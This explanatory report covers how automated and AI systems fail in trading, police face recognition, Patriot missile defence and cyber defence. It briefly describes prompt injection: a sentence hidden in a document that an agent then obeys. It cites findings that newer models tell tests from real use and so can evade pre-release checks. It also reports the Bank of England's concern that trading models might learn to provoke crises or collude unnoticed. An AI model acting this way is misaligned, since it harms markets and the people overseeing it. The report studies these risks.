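# How AI and automated systems fail in financial trading, biometric identification, missile defence and cyber defence

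## How these systems decide, and the ways they can fail

Banks, police forces, armies and companies use software for many decisions that people once made unaided. Trading programs buy and sell shares. Biometric systems compare a face or a fingerprint with stored records to identify the person. Air and missile defence systems classify objects on radar as friendly or hostile and can launch an interceptor. Cyber defence products monitor computers and networks for intruders and shut them out. Some of this software contains artificial intelligence (AI), which here means a model that engineers fitted to data. Much of it does not, and many of the best-documented failures involve only instructions that somebody wrote too loosely.

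The four kinds of system work in roughly the same way. Software takes in data, reduces it to a score or a set of yes-or-no tests, and compares the result with a threshold, the level above which it counts as a trade signal, a match or a threat. The software then acts or passes the result to a person who acts. The fields differ most in how much time this last step leaves to reconsider.

### One decision in each field

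A trading firm might use a program to trade one company's shares (the figures here are invented). The program takes in the exchange's stream of prices and orders and forecasts that the price will rise 0.03 percent over the next second. That is above its threshold of 0.02 percent, the cost of buying and selling again, so it sends an order for 500 shares. Before the order reaches the exchange, a second piece of software checks it against limits on size, price and the firm's total exposure. At the fastest firms all this takes far less than a thousandth of a second, so nobody can stop that order, but a person can stop the ones that follow. A trader who notices something odd can use a kill switch, which cuts the program off from the market, so the losses from a faulty program depend largely on how long somebody takes to notice. Many exchanges also have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading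 automatically when prices move too far.

A police face search is slower. It starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell. British police can compare this "probe" image with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. The software turns each face into a string of numbers, called a template, and computes a score for how similar two templates are. It returns photographs that score above the threshold as possible matches. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, says in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that this takes seconds. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. An investigating officer reviews them again and has to look for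 corroboration, because a match counts as intelligence, not evidence. Either of them can drop the match, and the software sets no deadline.

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American crew in Kuwait operating Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an apparent missile. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but the radar had picked up a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer compared the track's flight profile with programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It also sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly military aircraft are equipped to answer. It got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's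 IFF set had lost power. The computer classified the track by matching it to the criteria rather than by calculating a score in the usual sense. The track met every criterion, so a missile symbol appeared on the screen, heading straight for the battery. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between classification and impact.

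Security software has even less time. Suppose an employee opens an e-mail attachment, the word processor starts a second program, and that program begins to rewrite hundreds of files. Ransomware does this, but so does a legitimate encryption tool. The security software receives a record of each step from the operating system, checks the file against a list of known malicious files, and may also use a model to score the behaviour, for example from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold set by the vendor or the customer, the software stops the process and quarantines the file. It can do this within moments, because the files might be lost if it waited a minute. An analyst reads the alert afterwards and can release the file. A cautious customer can instead set the software to raise an alert and wait, but an intruder may then finish before anyone looks.

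### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers call the police arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. Patriot can work either way. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, regards automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement. The argument for automatic mode is that operators have little time to act. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give two Iraqi missile types flight times of 3 to 4 and 6 to 7 minutes, and Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for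 direct human control.

The labels describe who has authority, but they are a poor guide to whether that person can use it. In the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, while the MIT slides say that people believed the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 happened in automatic mode. The difference may matter less than it seems, because in either mode the crew saw the same wrong symbol on the screen, had no direct link to headquarters, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

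That training encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have also measured in experiments. It occurs even when there is no time pressure. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that British inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on face recognition and took inappropriate action.

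### Rules, learned models and agents

Patriot used rule-based automation to classify the Tornado. The computer applied criteria that people had written, rather than learning them from data. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought that programmers should have made them narrower, based on what Iraq actually had. The limits on a trading order, the exchange's circuit breaker and the list of known malicious files are rule-based too. An advantage of such rules is that an investigator can read them afterwards and find the one that was wrong.

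Nobody has managed to write down good rules for telling two faces apart, so developers of modern face recognition use a learned model, which is software whose behaviour is fitted to data. They adjust the model on large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. Trading firms use learned models to forecast prices, and security vendors use them to rate programs that are not yet on any list. Most products mix the two approaches by comparing a learned score with a threshold that a person picked.

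An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools to reach a goal. Given a security alert to investigate, an agent might read the logs, run a few commands and disconnect a server, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Agents fit most easily into trading and cyber defence, where the tools are already software; neither the police search nor the Patriot engagement above involved one. An agent's behaviour is harder to check than a single score. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) point out in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that language models' outputs are somewhat random by design. The same input can therefore lead to different actions. Trading strategies are usually tested on past prices, but finance researchers broadly agree that this is not enough for agents of this kind, according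 to a literature review by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Fails, What Works*.

### Why the threshold cannot fix both errors

A detector can report a threat that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed detection). In biometrics, the corresponding errors are a false match and a false non-match. Essex Police (2026) therefore warn that no single figure can describe the accuracy of their face recognition cameras. They use one figure for how often the system recognises people on the watchlist and another for how often it raises an alert for people who are not on it.

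Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more genuine matches, and lowering it accepts more of both, because the two groups' scores overlap. Genuine matches mostly score higher, but a blurred picture of the right man can score below a sharp picture of his double. Only a better picture or a better model reduces the overlap. When a score is close to the threshold, a trivial change in the input can also change the decision.

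In 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered British police to use a higher threshold for facial recognition matches, after a laboratory review found that the database's software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. This bias was much smaller at the higher threshold, but the share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found from internal documents that forces complained they were losing leads and that the council reversed the order the following month. These figures do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, which one would need to know to judge either decision.

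Face recognition scores mean little by themselves, because products use different scales. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, describes thresholds between 0 and 1 and mentions 0.6 for some live police systems. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) reports results for another product at thresholds of 3052 and 3981. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance that two pictures show the same person.

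### Rare events and the flood of false alarms

How far anyone can trust an alarm depends also on the base rate, meaning how common the thing searched for is among everything examined. Suppose that a detector of network intrusions is 99 percent accurate, in the sense that it flags 99 percent of attacks and passes 99 percent of harmless events. It examines a million events, of which ten are attacks. It will flag 9.9 of the ten on average. It will also flag 1 percent of the 999,990 harmless events, about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is

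9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A "detector" that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999 percent of these events, which shows how little a bare accuracy figure is worth here. The table keeps the detection rate at 99 percent and improves only the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
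| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 50% |

The table flatters the detector, because in practice a threshold strict enough for the bottom row would also miss more attacks.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) does this calculation for a small office network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson thought the person on duty would learn to ignore them all. Larwood and colleagues call this disuse. It is the opposite of automation bias, and a system can cause it even when it works exactly as specified.

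The same arithmetic applies to face recognition in public places. Under College of Policing guidance, false alerts should be no more than 0.1 percent of the number of people who walk past the camera. If 50,000 people pass, that allows up to 50 false alerts. If five of those people are on the watchlist and the system identifies all five, 50 of the 55 alerts would be false. In a search of a stored database, false matches also become more likely as the database grows, because each added record is another chance of a false match.

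### When the conditions change, or an opponent changes them

The calculation assumes that error rates stay constant, but they often change. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those in which it is used. For example, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is cluttered and misidentification is far more likely. Hawley calls such logic "brittle" because it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

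An opponent can also cause the error on purpose with adversarial input, which is data designed to make a system err. For example, an attacker can hide a sentence in a document so that an AI agent follows it as though the agent's owner had written it. Popchanovska and colleagues count this technique, called prompt injection, among the attacks already carried out on systems in use.

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many systems at once because they share a part, a supplier or a model. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world on the same day. Low error rates on individual machines do not protect against this kind of failure. Even a watchful operator cannot stop it if one step triggers the next too fast for anyone to intervene, a property accident theorists call tight coupling.

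### Where the evidence comes from

Accident investigations explain individual failures in the most depth. The Tornado board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and it concluded that the IFF set was probably silent because of a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. But investigations do not count the nights when the same criteria misread a track and a crew held fire, so they cannot give a failure rate. Collections of incidents do not solve this problem. Popchanovska and colleagues assembled 9,705 news articles on AI incidents, but the articles came from databases that define harm differently, and they omit any failure that journalists did not hear about.

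In the laboratory's test of the British police software, the software returned the true match in over 99 percent of searches when the person was in the database. That figure applies to the test's pictures at the setting the police use, and it doesn't cover what the officer does next. Results from staged tests, in which a whole system faces a mock attack, depend on who designs the attack. Axelsson doubted one set of good results for intrusion detectors because the detectors' developers had already seen training data very like the test data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that the newest models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test before release can miss a dangerous capability.

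Theory can show why a design ought to fail, but Axelsson admitted that his starting probabilities were assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with lower stakes than a real crew faces. Comparisons before and after a safeguard is introduced reflect real conditions, but other things change at the same time. Surveys record what people believe about their tools, and those beliefs can be mistaken. About a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a face match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

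The British police search has undergone a laboratory test, an inspection and a survey of its users, and it ran briefly at a different threshold. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from it by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

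## How far AI is in use, and what supervisors and experts expect

Most large financial firms now use AI for something, but few say they let it make decisions entirely by itself. Surveys, the main evidence on adoption in finance and cyber defence, can't establish much more than this. Police forces can count their face searches, but armies disclose much less about how they run their missile defences.

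### Banks and trading firms

The most detailed British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75 percent were already using AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. Firms said that 55 percent of their separate uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and that 2 percent were fully autonomous.

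The Bank wrote "automated" when it first published the 55 percent figure, but "autonomous" when it repeated the figure in a footnote to its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). "Automated" is the safer word, because a program that rejects every loan application below a fixed score automates a decision, but few people would call it autonomous. The Bank classed only 24 percent of these automated use cases as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to a person.

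The 2 percent is a share of use cases, not of trades, loans or money, so a system that trades billions of pounds counts the same as a tool that sorts e-mail. Firms rated 62 percent of all their use cases as low in importance and 16 percent as high, so the systems in the 2 percent could be trivial or very important.

The Bank also defined AI broadly, as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including tasks that "previously required human intelligence". Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the survey, with 32 percent of use cases. It adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17 percent. Forty-six percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied the models, and 34 percent said they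 understood it completely.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 52 percent were adopting agentic AI, the industry's name for agents, including 29 percent that were only running pilots and 23 percent that had gone further. This is compatible with the Bank's much lower figure of 2 percent because the Centre counted firms and the Bank counted use cases. A firm with one trial agent and forty ordinary models counts towards the Centre's 52 percent but might add nothing to the Bank's figure.

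The Cambridge sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Firms chose whether to take part, the researchers recruited them through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and 37 percent had fewer than 50 employees. The Centre warns that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to answer, and that nobody checked the answers independently. Different samples can produce very different results. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21 percent of British financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. The Bank's figure was 75 percent. Firm size may explain part of the gap, since larger firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to use AI.

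The risk of a market crash depends on how much of this AI is trading. In the Cambridge survey, about 40 percent of both fintechs (young technology-based finance companies) and traditional institutions were at least piloting AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", but that category can include analysis that a person reads before deciding. The Bank of England looked more closely at firms that trade with their own money and at hedge funds that follow systematic strategies. Its market contacts said these firms used machine-learning models to predict prices. When the firms used more complex neural networks, they mostly used them within rule-based systems and with a human in the loop.

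Some firms were experimenting with networks that could trade on their own. This is harder than predicting a price, because the model must also decide how much to buy and when, respond to other traders, and stay within the law and the firm's appetite for risk. Such a network needs far more good data than many markets can supply. A network trained in calm conditions may behave unexpectedly in a volatile market, an example of the distribution shift described earlier.

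In April 2026 the Bank of England and its banking regulator warned that firms were deploying AI in trading and credit risk assessment, as Jakubowski reported in *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, concluded that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that posed such a threat, but it asked for further work on agents in payments and markets, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that, on the evidence so far, trading firms were using the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work, rather than for fully autonomous trading.

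Rule-based programs have long sent orders without a person approving each trade, and a firm may not think to mention them when asked about AI. Low figures for autonomous AI therefore do not show how much trading happens too fast for a person to check.

AI has spread further in lending, although the Bank thought in 2025 that its use in managing credit risk was still at an early stage overall. Some lenders used gradient boosting to screen applicants, score them and set prices. In the Cambridge survey, 54 percent of firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk. A bad lending model is unlikely to cause a crash within minutes, but if many banks' models share a flaw, the banks could all misprice the same loans for a long time before anyone notices.

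The Bank planned to repeat its survey in 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. The 55 and 2 percent figures describe 2024, before agents were common in finance, so they are weak evidence about the present.

### Cyber defence, policing and missile defence

Estimates for cyber defence vary just as widely. In the Bank's 2024 survey, 37 percent of financial firms used AI for cybersecurity. In the Cambridge survey, just over half were at least piloting it. The World Economic Forum's figure for 2026, also self-reported, is 77 percent of organisations. Those that answer "yes" may be using anything from a learned spam filter to an agent that disconnects servers. Some firms may also answer "no" by mistake, because security products can contain learned models that the customer never sees. Firms told the Bank they expected such "hidden" models to be among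 their fastest-growing risks.

Police disclosures are better in that they count what officers did. The Home Office's monthly figure is equivalent to roughly 300,000 face searches a year on the national database. But it does not show how many different people police were looking for, or how often a match changed what an officer did.

Missile defence has no comparable public count. Outsiders know that Patriot has an automatic mode, but not how often crews use it. Two newer US programmes, the Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) and the planned national missile shield, Golden Dome, require a great deal of automation, but secrecy makes it hard to tell whether it is rule-based, learned or a mixture. IBCS connects radars and launchers that used to work as separate units, so that a crew can fire using another unit's radar. A shared network could also spread one wrong classification to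 several crews who would once have relied on their own radars.

Armed forces also use language models, and in 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, and the Pentagon resisted them. The dispute does not show that anyone has put a language model in charge of a weapon. A model that summarises intelligence reports would also raise different risks from one that classifies radar tracks.

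### What financial supervisors fear

In its 2025 paper, the Bank explained how AI trading might turn a shock into a crash. If many funds use the same model, or train different models on the same data, they may end up holding similar investments, partly with borrowed money. If prices then fall, they may all have to sell at once. Each sale pushes prices down further for the others, so selling can be disastrous for the funds as a group even when it is sensible for each one. People in finance often call this herding, though strictly that means traders copying one another, and here the funds need not know that the others exist.

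The Bank also worried that a more autonomous model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely, and that several such models might learn to collude without their managers intending it or noticing. It acknowledged that AI could make markets safer by helping funds manage risk or giving investors more varied portfolios. The Bank was describing possible mechanisms and cited no crash that autonomous AI had caused. It is now helping to build a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios, partly to find out whether they behave alike.

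By July 2026 the Bank's most immediate concern about advanced AI was cyber attack. Recent models had become much better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and had disclosed 1,596 to the people who maintain it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

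Finding weaknesses helps both defenders and attackers, but an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Defenders must check each finding, work out which systems it affects, then write, test and install a fix. If they rush, the fix can cause an outage. The Bank of England therefore expects more operational trouble even in the best of its three scenarios, in which defenders stay ahead. In the middle scenario, large firms cope, but a shared supplier fails and disrupts several of them at once. In the worst scenario, either unfixed weaknesses accumulate until attackers can hit many institutions at once, or firms install untested fixes in an emergency. In both cases, the disruption spreads to payments and trading.

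The danger from rushed fixes seems to merit the most attention, because something similar has already happened without an attacker, when a faulty CrowdStrike update interrupted several important banking and payment services in July 2024. Firms' dependence on shared suppliers of AI models has also grown. In the Bank's 2024 survey, the three most common suppliers made up 44 percent of all those that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. British authorities can oversee suppliers that they designate as critical, but in April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A minister said the government expected to make its first designations that year.

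Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, gave a similar warning to G20 finance ministers in August 2026. His most immediate concern about the newest models was cyber risk, according to the Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). He also warned that heavy borrowing and optimism about AI could make a fall in markets worse. This second warning concerns the prices investors pay for AI companies, and would apply even if people placed every trade. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England and a member of the committee behind its July report, so his letter doesn't independently confirm the Bank's view.

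### What experts expect and companies disclose

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of expert opinion. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the sectors most vulnerable to most of these risks.

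The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a severe market crash might qualify without killing anyone. The 18 probabilities should not be combined as if the risks were independent, because one AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several of them. Doing so would wrongly put the chance of at least one catastrophe above 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

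Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Discussion between rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but it cannot make up for missing data. The panel also did not estimate how often a particular trading program, face search or missile battery fails. Its results give reason to investigate finance and defence closely, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often any system in those fields will fail.

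*Unmitigated?* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues in the same research group, examines whether large companies publicly acknowledge these risks. The group collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, used a language model to find and classify passages about AI risk, and had people review the classifications. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70. Companies in more vulnerable sectors were more likely to acknowledge a risk, but even where the experts had judged a sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, most companies did not mention it.

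This is weak evidence about how well companies manage AI. A company may manage a risk well without disclosing it, perhaps for competitive reasons, or publish a reassuring paragraph and do nothing. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable models because they are not publicly traded.

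## What theory predicts about accidents and escalation

Surveys show which risks worry people, but not why one faulty order or false alarm stays small while another spreads. Accident theorists have debated this since the 1980s, mostly in relation to nuclear plants, ships and aircraft. They disagree about whether a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents, which matters to anyone deciding how much to automate.

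### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argues that a major accident becomes almost inevitable when a system combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is no time to intervene. A market full of automatic orders is tightly coupled, as is a Patriot battery whose crew has a minute to decide, while a police face search is loosely coupled because a doubtful match can wait a week for an officer to review it.

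On this view, good management does not solve the problem, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, explains the dilemma in a study of software and military accidents (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). An organisation cannot fully combine the central control needed for trouble that spreads fast with what is needed for trouble that nobody has seen before, which is people on the spot who understand the equipment and can depart from the plan.

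Extra safety devices can make a system less safe because they add parts that interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

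Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. An exchange loosens the coupling by pausing trading when prices jump.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable sets no time limit, so even a very long safe record cannot strictly refute it. A more testable version of the theory predicts that, among equally well-run systems, the complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents per operation. A system that had both properties and ran for decades with no more accidents than simpler ones would count against this version.

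### High-reliability organisations

From the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, including two aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. They thought these organisations avoided accidents through practice and culture. Leaders treated safety as a goal alongside performance, staff studied near misses, and important jobs had backups. Authority could also pass to whoever was closest to the problem, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could abort a landing.

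Dulac and colleagues doubt that these examples count against Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather. Both systems are therefore loosely coupled, so Perrow's theory would also predict that they are fairly safe.

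The sailor's authority is also limited to stopping a landing, and the pilot can usually go round and try again. Missile defence has no equally safe way to stop, because a crew that holds fire may die if the missile is real. Trading is somewhere in between, because a kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought.

This theory becomes circular if researchers call an organisation highly reliable only once it has avoided accidents. A fair test would rate crews' training and culture beforehand, then count accidents among crews with the same equipment. If the highly rated crews had as many accidents as the others, that would count against the theory.

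### Two safeguards with a shared part

The two schools disagree most directly about backups. Suppose that a trading firm has two safeguards against runaway orders, and that each fails on one occasion in 1,000 when the firm needs it (all the figures in this example are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that both safeguards read prices from the same data feed, which fails on one occasion in 10,000 and disables them both. Each safeguard still fails about once in 1,000 overall, with one failure in ten coming from the feed and the rest from its own faults. The chance that both fail is now about

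0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because neither fails any more often than before. A third safeguard on the same feed would hardly help, whereas three fully independent safeguards would all fail together only once in a billion occasions.

Systems can also fail together because they share something other than equipment, such as maintenance. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off all three oil plugs. AI systems could share a model, a cloud provider or a set of training data. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that a compromise anywhere in this supply chain can expose otherwise unconnected organisations.

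In a 2016 report quoted by Gizmodo, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned that many weapons of the same type could fail at the same time if they had the same flaw.

Copies of a program offer even less protection than copies of a machine, because a second copy would carry out the same wrong instructions as the first. According to Dulac and colleagues, most software-related accidents result from a misunderstanding about what the software was supposed to do.

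### How armed forces buy software

Ding thinks both schools start looking for causes too late, when a system is already in service. He blames the "waterfall" method the US military has typically used to acquire software. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it try it out near the end, when changes are expensive. As a result, confusing screens and known faults can remain when the system enters service.

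One of his cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The accident involved confusing controls and human error rather than a learned model. The crowded waterway and a steering system that let different stations control different propellers fit Perrow's theory, while the crew's fatigue and insufficient training on that system fit the high-reliability theory.

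Ding accepts both explanations but asks why the system was so hard to use. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The people modernising the system had not consulted the Navy's experts on how humans use machines, and when the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated functions, the ship's commander had grown used to running it in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. His use of backup mode is a problem for the high-reliability school, which values operators' freedom to work around procedures.

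The best evidence for Ding's theory would be a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that more training could not have fixed. He finds one in the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991, when a timing error let through a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a fix but had not made it a priority, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

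Ding also examines a success. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, developed a flight-planning tool with constant feedback from its users. When the tool struggled with the number of flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, engineers and users worked out several fixes within 12 hours.

This comparison is limited evidence because Ding's main cases are three accidents and one success, all American, and the success lasted 17 days. If most US military software is built with the waterfall method, most accidents will involve such software even if the method is harmless. Ding's argument would be weaker if a larger sample showed that systems designed with early help from users had just as many accidents. Frequent updates also carry risks, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed, and Ding thinks that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command and control.

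The theories can all be partly right. Ding points out that the way an army buys its software may be why its system ends up complex and tightly coupled.

### When forced sales trigger more sales

The chain of forced sales that the Bank of England fears is a simple case of tight coupling. Suppose that ten funds hold the same share, which trades at $100. Each fund has a limit and must sell its whole holding if the price falls that far, perhaps because it has borrowed money and its lender insists. Each sale pushes the price down by another 50 cents. (These figures are invented too.)

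In one market, ten funds have limits spread out at $99, $97, $95 and so on down to $81. Bad news takes the price to $96. The first two funds sell, which lowers the price to $95 and triggers the third. Its sale lowers the price to $94.50, but the fourth fund's limit is $93, so the selling stops. In another market, all ten funds have the same limit of $90, the average of the spread-out limits.

| News alone takes the price to | Result with spread-out limits | Result with identical limits |
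|---|---|---|
| $96 | 3 funds sell; price ends at $94.50 | None sell; $96 |
| $93 | 5 funds sell; $90.50 | None sell; $93 |
| $91 | 6 funds sell; $88 | None sell; $91 |
| $90 | 7 funds sell; $86.50 | All 10 sell; $85 |

Identical limits keep the market calmer until the news is bad enough to trigger them. Then one more dollar of bad news, from $91 to $90, lowers the final price by $6, compared with $1.50 when the limits are spread out. The table probably understates the fall with identical limits, because ten simultaneous sales would leave buyers no time to arrive, and each sale might lower the price by more than 50 cents. Spreading the limits out would not help if they were only 25 cents apart, because each sale would trigger the next until every fund had sold.

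### How AI could speed up a financial crisis

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to argue that AI could make crises faster and more severe. In the model, investors choose whether to run or stay based partly on what they expect others to do. For example, suppose running pays $100, while staying pays $105 if most others stay and $70 if most of them run. If p is the chance that most others run, staying pays 105 − 35p dollars on average, which is less than $100 when p is above one in seven. An investor who thinks a crisis is unlikely may therefore still be right to run, and running makes the crisis more likely.

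AI investors in the model have more precise information about the state of the market, so they are less likely to stay invested by mistake. They also rely on common data, so they tend to reach the same conclusion. They are fast enough to leave while prices are still good, which makes staying worse for everyone else. As the share of fast AI investors grows, a crisis can begin in a market whose underlying condition is healthier. AI amplifies weaknesses that markets already have: heavy borrowing, a shortage of buyers and a lack of information about who owes what.

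AI can also stabilise a market, because well-informed investors can see when a shock is mild and hold their positions. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect markets to be calmer on ordinary days but worse in the extremes, much like the market with identical limits. If they are right, several years of calm trading would give supervisors little evidence about whether AI had made a crash less likely.

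The argument is theoretical, and its importance depends on the share of money that fast, similar systems control. The Bank of England's finding that trading firms mainly use more autonomous AI for lower-risk work suggests that this share is still small. The run might also never start if the systems' forecasts diverged under stress, because some would buy while others sold. Danielsson thinks that similar forecasts are a real danger, and his lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) list a "model monoculture", in which firms and public authorities use the same few frontier models, among the financial system's main vulnerabilities.

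### Flash wars

Scharre fears a military equivalent of stock market flash crashes such as the one in May 2010. He called it a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have.

Suppose two rival countries' drones patrol the same strait. Country A's drones switch on their targeting radar if a foreign aircraft comes within 10 kilometres. Country B's drones jam any targeting radar that locks on to them. Country A's drones treat jamming as an attack and open fire. Each rule seems defensive and each program works as written, but one drone that drifts off course could start a battle within seconds. Neither country could easily find the problem in testing, because each keeps its rules secret. The digital rights group EFF (2018) considered complex interactions between military AI systems the technology's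 greatest risk and thought them impossible to model.

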